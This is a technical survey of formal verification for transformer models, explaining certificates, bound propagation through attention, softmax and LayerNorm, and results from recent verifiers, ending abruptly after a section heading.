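# Formal verification of transformers and certified bounds after compression

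## What it means to certify a transformer's behaviour

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, including inputs that nobody has ever run. The field took its methods from hardware and software verification, and its first successes came with fairly simple networks, many of them image classifiers. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verification algorithm for transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

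The transformer people use is often a compressed version of the one its developers trained. To save memory and time, developers delete weights, store them in fewer bits or train a smaller model to imitate the original. Anyone who tested or verified the original (the parent model) then needs to know which findings still hold for the compressed model. A proof can settle this, but only once the computation, the claim and the set of inputs are defined exactly.

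### From tokens to logits

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. It returns one number, a logit, for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit is the model's output. In a language model the possible answers are the tokens that might come next.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer small enough to follow by hand. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points. The model's task is to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so for the input 48, 50, 7, 49 it should return 50. Its vocabulary has 64 tokens, one for each possible number, and it represents each token as a vector of 32 numbers.

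The model first looks up each token's embedding in a table of learned vectors. It then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position, so the vector for the 49 is the sum of one for "49" and one for "fourth place". This gives four vectors, x_1 to x_4. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector at each position the residual stream, because every later component adds its output to it.

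An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the vectors by learned matrices to produce queries, keys and values, and for an output at position i it computes:

- query, keys and values: q_i = W_Qᵀ x_i, k_j = W_Kᵀ x_j, v_j = W_Vᵀ x_j
- scores: s_j = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key vector
- attention pattern: a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_l exp(s_l)
- output: y_i = W_Oᵀ Σ_j a_j v_j

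The third line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds y_i to the residual stream at position i. In models that generate text, a causal mask limits the sums to positions up to i.

If we substitute the first line into the others, the four matrices appear only in two products. The scores depend on W_Q W_Kᵀ, which Elhage and colleagues call the query–key (QK) circuit and which determines where the head attends. The head's output depends on W_V W_O, the output–value (OV) circuit. For a fixed attention pattern, the OV circuit is a linear map. The QK circuit is harder to handle because each score multiplies two vectors that both change with the input.

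In the trained models, Gross and colleagues found that the score rises by about 1.24 each time the key token rises by one, almost regardless of the query. For the example input this puts the score of 50 about 1.24 above that of 49, 2.47 above that of 48 and more than 50 above that of 7. Softmax turns these differences into weights of roughly 0.73, 0.21, 0.06 and practically zero. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the residual stream at the final position into 64 logits. Through it the OV circuit copies: a token with full attention raises its own logit about 21.7 further than it raises the others, on average. The logit of 50 therefore leads that of 49 by about (0.73 − 0.21) × 21.7, or 11, and the model answers 50. This lead over the runner-up is the margin. (The sum uses averages over the 151 models and ignores small contributions from position and from the last token's own embedding.)

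Larger models repeat and extend this scheme. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) writes out GPT-2 small in full. The model has 12 blocks of 12 heads and uses vectors of 768 numbers. In each block, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the heads. It applies a linear map, a fixed curved function on each number, and another linear map to one position at a time. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) comes before the heads and again before the MLP. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their spread, and applies a learned gain and shift. The divisor depends on the input, so LayerNorm is another nonlinear step that a proof has to cover.

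### Certificates

A certificate is a statement about a model, computed by a procedure that guarantees the statement holds for every input in a stated set. It has three parts: the model with all its weights fixed, the set of inputs (the domain), and the property. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) writes the general form as "for all x in C, h(x) > 0", where C is the domain and h might be the margin of the correct answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for the annual competition for verification tools, where each instance consists of a network, a condition on the input, a condition on the output and a time limit. Compression changes the model, so a certificate for a parent model does not automatically carry over to its compressed version.

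A method is sound if it never certifies something false. If the smallest margin anywhere in the domain is 3, a sound method can return "at least 2.5" or "at least −10", but not "at least 3.4". A bound is tight if it lies close to the true worst case, so 2.5 is tighter than −10, which is too loose to be useful. A method is complete if, given enough time, it either certifies a true property or produces a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property.

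Complete verification is computationally demanding because finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for simple networks, as Shi and colleagues note. No known algorithm avoids impractically long running times in bad cases, so verifiers for transformers mostly compute sound bounds and return no verdict when the bound is too weak. Ataei points out that without a guarantee on the distance between the bound and the true value, it is impossible to tell whether the certificate is weak or the model is fragile.

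Testing certifies a model's behaviour only if it covers every input in the domain. Gross and colleagues proved results for the maximum-finding model this way, by running all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Most domains are too large for this, and even a long search can miss counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues showed this by training 26 small networks, two of them vision transformers (transformers that classify images), to answer wrongly at chosen points and correctly everywhere around them. They then searched for the errors with projected gradient descent, an attack that moves an input step by step towards a wrong answer, using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and with a second suite of attacks. The searches missed 206 planted counterexamples, including all 20 in the vision transformers, so a tester relying on them would have reported that a false property held. In the larger vision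 transformer, an input has 75 numbers, each of which can change by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the planted points lay on average about 0.0007 from an input that the model classifies correctly.

The same networks exposed errors in verifiers. The 2023 version of the tool Marabou wrongly reported that it had verified 90% of the planted cases in one vision transformer and 100% in the other. Two other leading tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave false results for some networks with average pooling because a library they share contained a wrong assumption, which its developers have since corrected. A program can therefore give wrong results even when the algorithm it implements has been proved sound. Because of this risk, the competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong result and award 10 for a right one. Rounding by computers can also introduce errors, because most proofs assume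 exact real numbers.

### Local robustness, global performance and agreement

Most existing certificates establish local robustness, meaning that the model's answer does not change near one given input. Shi and colleagues take a correctly classified sentence, let the vectors of chosen words move by up to a distance ε, and compute a lower bound on the margin across all such changes. If the bound is positive, no such change can alter the answer. The certificate covers only the neighbourhood of that sentence. The models are also small. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues describe two vision transformers, with two and three layers, in which the designers replaced LayerNorm with batch normalisation, which becomes a fixed linear operation after training. Each pixel may change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range.

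Gross and colleagues certify global performance by proving that a model's accuracy is at least some bound b. Accuracy here is the expected share of correct answers over a stated input distribution, which in their case gives every sequence of four numbers equal probability. They measure tightness as b divided by the true accuracy. Exhaustive checking gives a ratio of exactly 1, with an average accuracy of 0.9992, and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof that treats the QK and OV circuits separately takes about 2²⁵ operations and gives an average b of 0.953. Such a bound allows some failures without identifying the inputs that cause them, so it does not guarantee a correct answer on any particular input.

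The property most directly relevant to compression is agreement with another model. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines it for two networks and a domain R as both giving the same highest-ranked answer for every x in R. This is called top-1 equivalence. Bollig's motive is to replace a large network with a much smaller one that agrees with it. A numerical version, epsilon-equivalence, requires the outputs of the two networks to differ by at most ε on every input in the domain. Networks with close outputs can still fail top-1 equivalence. If one model gives logits of 2.00 and 1.99 and the other gives 1.99 and 2.00, the logits differ by only 0.01, but the models give different answers.

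Measuring accuracy or robustness is no substitute for checking that two models agree. Two models that are each right on 99% of inputs may disagree on as many as 2% of them, if their errors fall on different inputs. Agreement does not imply correctness either, since a compressed model that always agrees with the original repeats all of its mistakes. The competition's standard specification language could not express properties involving several networks until version 2.0, which Ladner and colleagues report as new in 2026.

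### Which inputs count as a small change to a text

An image's neighbourhood is easy to describe because every pixel can shift a little and the result is still an image. Sentences are discrete, so researchers have settled on two substitutes for this kind of neighbourhood.

One domain of permitted inputs is the ball around embeddings that Shi and colleagues use, in which the vector of a chosen word may move anywhere within distance ε. The other is defined by a list of permitted synonyms for each word. *S-GBT* (2026) fills the list with a word's nearest neighbours in embedding space, up to a fixed distance, while *SAFER* (2020) also caps the number of words that may change. The examples in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) include "best" for "better" and "films" for "movies", in either direction. Every input in such a domain is an actual sentence, but the number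 of sentences grows quickly with length. Twenty words with five synonyms each allow 6²⁰ versions, about 3.7 quadrillion. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues avoid listing them in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) by modelling the permitted replacements as a simplex, a solid figure with the replacements at its corners, and bounding the network's output over the whole figure.

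A ball in embedding space includes vectors that correspond to no sentence. In the maximum-finding model, exactly 64 vectors at each position correspond to a token, while any ball around one of them contains infinitely many vectors and perhaps none of the other 63. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. A certificate for the ball holds for any real sentence inside it, but a failure to certify is harder to interpret, because the vector that violates the property may not correspond to any text. Shrinking the ball makes verification easier, but in the experiments of Casadio and colleagues, smaller balls also contained fewer unseen sentences with the same meaning.

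Sentences with nearby vectors can also differ in meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the speaker was human, and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence's vector falls inside the verified region, the certificate guarantees a wrong classification. Synonym lists have a milder version of this problem, since replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

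### Deductive and statistical certificates

A deductive certificate holds for every input in its domain, while a statistical certificate rests on a random sample and holds with a stated probability. For text, the usual statistical method is randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and certifies the most common answer. The guarantee applies to the model combined with this voting procedure, not to the model alone. *CluCERT* (2025) applies a method of this family to ChatGPT-3.5 under word substitutions, with an error probability of 0.05.

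Statistical methods can handle larger models than deductive verifiers can. In the survey by Casadio and colleagues, the deductive verifiers for transformers handled models with about a million parameters, while randomised smoothing handled models with up to a billion.

### Four ways to compress a model

Pruning sets selected weights to zero or removes whole heads, neurons or layers. The remaining weights keep their values unless developers retrain the model.

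Quantisation stores each weight, and sometimes each intermediate value, in fewer bits. It leaves the layers and the connections between them unchanged. With four bits, a weight can take 16 values. If these are evenly spaced and cover the weight's range, rounding changes the weight by at most half the gap between neighbouring values. Binary networks are the extreme case, with weights of +1 or −1. One traffic-sign classifier in the 2026 competition has 1,775,264 parameters, of which all but 2,368 are binary.

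Low-rank approximation replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while a 768 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 768 matrix have 98,304 in total. The layer still accepts and returns vectors of the same length, so the rest of the network needs no change.

Distillation trains a new, usually smaller network to imitate the parent's outputs. It preserves the task and, in most cases, the format of inputs and outputs. The new network may have fewer layers and narrower vectors, and its weights need not correspond to the parent's. A proof that the two models agree therefore cannot rely on matching their weights one by one, as it can after rounding or pruning.

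## Carrying bounds through the layers

A verifier cannot run a network on every point of a continuous domain, so it works with sets. For each operation in order, it computes a set that contains every value the operation can produce from the sets before it. If each step is sound in this way, the final set contains every possible output, and a positive margin everywhere in that set is a certificate. A negative margin somewhere in the set is inconclusive, because the set usually also contains points that the network never produces. These spurious points accumulate to a degree that depends on the kind of set used.

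### Intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes

Interval bound propagation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network. It takes little compute, but it treats the numbers as if they varied independently. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a two-variable example. Let x_1 and x_2 each lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute y_1 = x_1 + x_2 and y_2 = x_1 − x_2. Both results lie between −2 and 2. Their sum is 2x_1, which also lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic adds the endpoints and returns [−4, 4], twice the true width.

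Subtracting a number from itself has the same effect. The true value of y_1 − y_1 is 0, but intervals again give [−4, 4]. This matters for compression because a verifier that computes separate intervals for two models can overstate the difference between them. If a logit ranges from −2 to 2 in both a parent model and an identical copy, the two models appear to differ by as much as 4.

Linear bound propagation keeps two linear functions of the input for each number, one that never exceeds it and one that never falls below it. In the example, both functions for y_1 are x_1 + x_2, so y_1 + y_2 simplifies to 2x_1 and y_1 − y_1 to 0. The bounds start to lose precision at nonlinear operations such as the activation function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For r = ReLU(y_1), CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, takes the line through ReLU's values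 at the two ends of y_1's range as the upper bound, here r ≤ y_1/2 + 1. For the lower bound, it can use any line αy_1 with α between 0 and 1. The variant α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached from a centre by moving along each of a list of vectors, called generators, by any amount between −1 and 1. These amounts are called coefficients, and different numbers can share them. If e_1 and e_2 stand for the unknown values of x_1 and x_2, then y_1 is e_1 + e_2 and y_1 − y_1 is exactly 0. At the ReLU, the verifier writes r = y_1/2 + 1/2 + e_3/2, where the new coefficient e_3 covers the approximation error.

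The three kinds of set give different bounds for r − r, whose true value is 0. Intervals place r between 0 and 2, so they give [−2, 2]. Linear bounds with α = 1/2 give [−1, 1] if the verifier computes them forwards and subtracts one bound from the other. The zonotope gives 0 because both copies of r contain the same e_3. But it treats e_3 as independent of y_1. When y_1 is 2, r must also be 2, but the zonotope allows anything from 1 to 2.

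Every relaxed operation adds generators, so zonotopes become slow to compute with in large networks. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that verifiers therefore remove some generators. It traces the method to work by Girard in 2005 on systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour, and its first use on neural networks to Gehr and colleagues in 2018.

### Operations in a transformer block

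Linear bounds and zonotopes pass through some parts of a transformer block without loss. Other parts need a relaxation because they multiply or divide two quantities that both depend on the input, or apply a curved function.

| Operation | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value and output matrices | Exact | Affine map |
| Residual sum | Exact | Addition |
| Query–key product | Relaxed | Multiplies two changing numbers |
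| Softmax | Relaxed | Exponentials and a division |
| Attention-weighted sum | Relaxed | Multiplies changing weights by changing values |
| LayerNorm | Mean exact, division relaxed | The divisor depends on the input |
| MLP activation | Relaxed | Bent or curved function |

The product is the most characteristic of these, since it appears twice in every attention head. Suppose an entry x of a query lies between 1 and 3, and the matching entry y of a key lies between 2 and 4. Neither x − 1 nor y − 2 can be negative, so (x − 1)(y − 2) ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives a lower bound, xy ≥ 2x + y − 2. In the same way, (x − 1)(4 − y) ≥ 0 gives an upper bound, xy ≤ 4x + y − 4. For x between l_x and u_x and y between l_y and u_y, the general form is:

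- lower plane: l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y
- upper plane: u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

At the centre of the box, where x = 2 and y = 3, the product is 6 and the lower and upper planes give 5 and 7. At the corner where x = 3 and y = 4, the product is 12 and the lower plane gives 8. This gap of 4 is the largest in the box. It equals the width of x's range times the width of y's range, so doubling both ranges quadruples it. A score adds up many such products (64 in GPT-2 small), each with its own gap.

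Shi and colleagues derived these planes and proved that no other planes have a smaller average gap over the box. The average gap in the example is 1. Richer sets can avoid the relaxation. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes that products are exact for polynomial zonotopes, in which coefficients may multiply one another. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes such a method, in which only functions such as the exponential still need an approximation. The number of terms grows, however, so the verifier must simplify the set from time to time.

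Shi and colleagues bound softmax by combining simpler relaxations. They bound each exponential from above by the line through its end points and from below by a tangent. Softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials, so each lower bound must stay positive. The tangent at d crosses zero at d − 1, so they choose d less than one unit above the lowest possible score. They bound the reciprocal of the sum the same way, then treat the division as a product and bound it with the planes above. Other methods get tighter bounds by treating softmax as a single function.

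### The first transformer verifiers

Shi and colleagues tested their method on transformers with one to three layers, four attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers. They trained the models from scratch to tell positive from negative reviews in two datasets, Yelp and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The perturbation moves the vector of one word, and a binary search finds the certified radius, which is the largest distance at which the verifier can certify the answer. The table gives Euclidean distances averaged over ten test sentences and all word positions. The last column is the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the model's answer, which they found by trying every word.

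| Dataset and layers | Intervals | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

With three layers on Yelp, linear bounds certify a radius about 100 million times larger than intervals do, but this is still only 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. Loose bounds may not explain the whole gap, since a vector that corresponds to no word might change the answer at a smaller distance. However, the values in the last column barely change as layers are added, while the certified radius on Yelp falls by 85%, which suggests that most of the decline comes from the bounds and not from the models.

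The direction of the calculation also affects the result. A backward method rewrites a value late in the network in terms of earlier and earlier values, so positive and negative weights can cancel before the verifier takes any worst case. This takes a lot of computation in a transformer because every position depends on every other. Shi and colleagues therefore compute bounds forwards through attention and backwards elsewhere. On smaller Yelp models, a fully forward method certified an average radius of 0.599 in 12 seconds, and a fully backward method certified 0.947 in 140 seconds. The combined method certified 0.946 in 26 seconds.

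*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeepT, a verifier based on zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope lets each coefficient vary separately, which suits perturbations that are bounded separately in each coordinate. DeepT's multi-norm zonotope can also limit coefficients jointly, which suits perturbations that move a word's vector a total distance of up to ε. The paper reports average certified radii 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. It also reports certifying long sentences in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms, where checking each combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

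Later papers disagree about how the two methods compare. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepT as more precise but slower than the combined method of Shi and colleagues. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepT as more efficient but says it certifies no more than backward propagation. The two papers may be comparing DeepT with different variants of the other method, since the combined variant and the fully backward one differ in speed and memory.

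### The obstacle of LayerNorm

All the models in the table above lack part of the standard transformer. Shi and colleagues removed LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation because it made their bounds almost useless. The standard deviation is computed from the squared differences between the numbers and their mean. If the verifier's range for one such difference is, say, −0.1 to 0.3, a valid linear lower bound on its square is 0. When many ranges include zero, the lower bound on the divisor comes close to zero, and the upper bound on the quotient becomes very large.

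In a one-layer Yelp model, the average certified radius was 0.019 with standard LayerNorm and 0.483 without its division by the standard deviation. The gap is wider relative to the distance to the nearest word that changed the answer, which was 15.4 with the division and 1.0 without it. The radius covered about 0.1% of that distance in the standard model and 48% in the other. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% with the division and 91.5% without it.

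Removing the division is therefore reasonable when training a new model that will be verified, but it does not help with existing models. Bonaert and colleagues, the GaLileo team and, in later work described below, Liu and colleagues all left the division out of their models, so we can infer little from their certified radii about a standard BERT or GPT-2, even one of the same size.

### Tuning the planes to the property

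Shi and colleagues chose the planes with the smallest average gap, but a certificate depends on the gap at the worst input in the domain. Huang and colleagues based a more flexible method on this observation. The product has a second pair of planes with the same average gap, which touch the surface on the opposite side of the box. In the earlier example, the second lower plane is 4x + 3y − 12. It is exact at the corner (3, 4) and off by 4 at the corner (1, 2), the reverse of the original plane.

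Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid bound with the same average gap. The plane halfway between them, 3x + 2y − 7, has a largest error of 2 instead of 4. Huang and colleagues give each product its own weight and use gradient descent to adjust the weights to raise the lower bound on the final margin. They also tried planes tangent to a curved bound on the product, but these gave smaller gains overall.

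Their models were the same size as those of Shi and colleagues, with one to three layers, and used the same two datasets. They perturbed one word at a time in 60 sentence–position pairs from Yelp and 50 from SST. With Euclidean distance, the averaged planes consistently increased the certified radius, but only by between 0.5% and 9%, which is small next to the remaining gap. The largest gain, from 0.1300 to 0.1415, came on the three-layer Yelp model, where the method beat the baseline on 58 of the 60 pairs. Checking one radius in a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the baseline, and each pair needed about 15 checks.

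In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive the same family of planes differently. At each point, the smaller of the two upper planes is the better bound, but the minimum of two planes is not linear. They rewrite it as min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), then replace the ReLU with the line α(a − b), where α lies between 0 and 1. The result is (1 − α)a + αb, a weighted average of the two planes. Using ReLU connects the problem to the large literature on bounding ReLU networks, including the slope tuning of α-CROWN. One version of their method picks one of the two planes for each product by a quick rule, and another tunes every α with a standard optimiser.

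Liu and colleagues used deeper models. These were standard transformers with one, two, three and six layers and 512-number vectors, and TinyBERT, a four-layer model distilled from BERT. They ran 140 verification tasks on each of ten models trained on SST or Yelp. They again moved one word's vector, and measured distance as the sum of the changes in its coordinates. With one layer, the gains were marginal on Yelp and absent on SST. With six layers, the tuned version certified radii up to 3.6 times the baseline's, and the quick rule up to 1.8 times. For TinyBERT, the tuned version reached about 2.7 times.

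These multiples are best cases, not averages, so they do not contradict the single-digit percentages of Huang and colleagues. A smaller test by Liu and colleagues also found small gains. At a fixed radius on the three-layer SST model, tuning the planes improved the lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.46%. Adding a better softmax bound raised the gain to 1.6%. Finding the largest radius for a six-layer SST model took 974 seconds with tuning, 13 with the quick rule and 11 with the baseline.

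### Why bounds loosen with depth

A relaxation depends on the ranges of its inputs, which come from earlier relaxations. If those ranges are too wide, the relaxation adds a larger error and passes on even wider ranges. This compounding is especially fast for products, because the error grows with the product of the two input widths. Attention also spreads the perturbation across positions. Huang and colleagues point out that a change to one word affects only that word's vector at the start, but affects every position from the second layer on.

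Interval arithmetic shows the effect most clearly. In a linear layer it uses the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative contributions that would cancel add up instead. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect in fully connected networks by using intervals for some intermediate ranges and comparing the final bounds with CROWN's. With two layers, where no intervals were needed, the bounds agreed to about eight decimal places. With four layers they differed by 2.5 to 5.6, and with six by about 750 to 790. The bounds remained sound throughout, but a margin known only to within several hundred units is too imprecise to certify anything.

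Linear bounds slow this growth but don't stop it, because errors accumulate even when each relaxation is the best available for its own operation. Ataei attributes CROWN's loose bounds on GPT-2 blocks to relaxing one operation at a time. The gains from better planes also increase with depth, since each improvement in an early layer narrows the ranges for all later layers.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. The property holds if every case passes. If a case fails, the verifier either finds a counterexample in it or divides it again.

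In the product example, cutting the range of x at 2 leaves two boxes, each with a largest gap of 2 instead of 4. Cutting the range of y as well leaves four boxes, each with a gap of 1, so reducing the error to a quarter takes four times as many cases for a single product. A ReLU needs only one cut, at zero, because the function is exactly the identity on one side and exactly zero on the other. A network with k undecided ReLUs can therefore need up to 2^k cases but no more. Bounds on products and exponentials never become exact, however finely the verifier divides the input ranges, and proving a property that holds by a very small margin may take an enormous number of cases.

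Most work on branch and bound has dealt with ReLU networks. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends it to other functions, including the products in vision transformers. Its method, GenBaB, computes good cutting points in advance and stores them in a table, because a poor choice creates unnecessary cases. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, which can bound thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

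Memory limits the size of network that such a tool can handle. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of a single hidden layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 input dimensions take up about 4 gigabytes, but running CROWN on a batch of 2,048 inputs needed almost 27. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory on each. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes for every neuron took more memory than the weights, so distributing the weights over more processors only partly solves the problem.

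### The largest certified models

The largest models with strictly proved end-to-end certificates are still far smaller than today's language models. The six-layer transformers of Liu and colleagues have about 9.4 million weights in their attention and MLP matrices, roughly ten times the size that Casadio and colleagues found in their survey. However, Liu and colleagues' models omit the division in LayerNorm, and the perturbation affects only one word.

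In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what is, to their knowledge, the first end-to-end verification of outputs for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and standard LayerNorm. Their method, based on polynomial zonotopes, approximates the stack of layers by a linear function around the given input and adds a remainder to cover the error. To keep the remainder small, they estimate it from sampled points and double the estimate for safety. The true error could exceed even the doubled estimate, so the result is not strictly a certificate. However, sampling and attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 small and the much smaller BERT-tiny.

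A proved formula for the remainder exists, but on a small four-layer transformer the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proved value, so a strict version would have to allow for an error at least 75 times larger. The perturbations are also small. Zhang and colleagues calculate that moving each coordinate by 0.001 to 0.002 covers 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token substitution, so even a strict proof at this radius would not cover a change of a single word.

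## Softmax and the query–key product

Softmax and the query–key product both need a relaxation, so it matters which relaxation loses more precision and whether that loss is avoidable. Until recently, most work on tightening the bounds focused on softmax.

### Why softmax looks like the obstacle

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) states the common view that softmax attention makes transformers harder to verify than feedforward networks. Each attention weight depends on every score because the denominator sums over all the keys. The weights must also sum to one, so a verifier that bounds each weight separately allows combinations that softmax can't produce.

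Separate bounds are easy to write down. The weight of key j rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. If each score s_i lies between l_i and u_i, the extreme weights are:

- lowest weight of key j: 1 / (1 + Σ exp(u_i − l_j)), summed over the other keys i
- highest weight of key j: 1 / (1 + Σ exp(l_i − u_j)), summed over the other keys i

If three keys have scores between 0 and 1, each softmax weight lies between 0.155 and 0.576. Suppose the keys carry the values 2, 1 and 0, and the verifier needs an upper bound on their weighted average. Maximizing each weight separately gives 2 × 0.576 + 1 × 0.576 + 0, or about 1.73, but the first two weights then add up to 1.15, and all three must sum to one. Enforcing that constraint lowers the bound to 1.42, with weights of 0.576, 0.269 and 0.155. Softmax can't produce these weights either, because the first weight reaches 0.576 only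 when both other scores are 0, which makes the other two weights equal.

A certificate can fail if the verifier ignores that softmax weights sum to 1. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. If the verifier treats the ranges separately, the first and second weights can both be 0.5, so it can't show that the first key gets the most attention. But because the weights sum to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second is at most 0.3. The first key therefore leads by at least 0.2.

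Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, replaced the linear bounds of earlier verifiers with curved ones. Their lower bounds are convex functions of the scores and their upper bounds are concave, so the region between them is a convex set, which standard optimisers can handle. They derived two families of bounds: exponential–reciprocal bounds, which express a softmax weight as 1 divided by a sum of exponentials, and log-sum-exp bounds, which express it as the exponential of minus the logarithm of that sum. Both keep the exact function where it has the required curvature and use a chord elsewhere.

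The table shows the bounds their formulas give on the first weight for two keys whose scores each lie between 0 and 2. At the point shown, the scores are equal, so the true weight is 0.5.

| Type of bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant interval | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential–reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The linear upper bound is looser here than the constant one, even though the constant bound ignores where the scores lie within their ranges. In some of the larger tests by Wei and colleagues, the linear bound was at least ten times looser.

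Wei and colleagues took tangent planes to the curved bounds so that they could use them in CROWN. On one of their image classifiers for handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 5/256, this raised the share of certified images from 30.0% to 71.6%. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the certified share rose only from 26.4% to 28.2% at the largest perturbation and did not rise at the two smallest. A crude softmax bound therefore lowers the certified share much more on some models than on others. Wei and colleagues left tight convex bounds for the query–key product to future work.

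### The exact worst case for scores in a box

When a verifier reaches softmax, it often has only an interval for each score and a fixed bound on each value. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi showed that in this case a verifier can find the largest weighted average exactly, without relaxing softmax.

With y_j = exp(s_j), the average is Σ v_j y_j / Σ y_j. If every y except y_i is held constant, this equals (v_i y_i + A) / (y_i + D), where A and D are constants. Its derivative with respect to y_i is (v_i D − A) / (y_i + D)², which never changes sign. We can therefore move each score to one end of its interval without lowering the average, so the maximum lies at a corner of the box of scores.

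Raising a key's score raises the softmax-weighted average if the key's value is above the average and lowers it if the value is below. The average is therefore largest when the keys with the highest values have their highest scores and all the others have their lowest. Once the verifier has sorted the keys by value, it only has to find the cut-off between the two groups, which leaves n + 1 candidates for the maximum among the 2ⁿ corners of a box with n scores.

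In the three-key example, raising no scores gives an average of 1. Raising the score of the key with value 2 gives 1.364, raising the next one as well gives 1.267, and raising all three gives 1 again. Separate weight intervals give an upper bound of 1.73, and adding the sum constraint lowers it to 1.42, but the exact maximum is 1.364. With 128 keys, the whole exact calculation took about 0.005 seconds.

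No sound method can improve on this bound using only the values and the score intervals, because some combination of scores in the box produces the maximum. A tighter bound requires information about how the scores vary together, or how a key's score varies with its value.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built the calculation into a CROWN-based verifier and tested it on small image classifiers that attend over image patches. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

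| Task | Largest pixel change | CROWN | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), attention and MLP | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, attention and MLP | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The digit rows include only images that the model classifies correctly. The last two rows count misclassified images as uncertified and use the better of the two methods' bounds for each wrong answer.

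The new method certified 62.5% of 24 trials with a four-key attention block, while α-CROWN and a branch-and-bound search each certified 50%. It took 0.03 seconds per trial, compared with 1.5 seconds for α-CROWN and 268 seconds for the search. On a block with a residual connection, however, α-CROWN certified 41.0% at the smaller of two perturbations, compared with 33.7% for the new method.

These gains are good evidence that earlier verifiers lost a lot of precision at softmax, but only weak evidence that softmax is hard to bound, since sorting a list was enough to recover the loss. In synthetic tests with 128 keys, replacing log-sum-exp bounds with the exact calculation reduced the gap between the certified bound and the best attack from 0.677 to 0.543. The remaining gap, about four fifths of the original, came from other parts of the verifier or from attacks that missed the true worst case.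 In one tiny example where the sources could be separated, bounding the values independently of the scores accounted for 0.157 of a total gap of 0.205.

### How far softmax can move the weights

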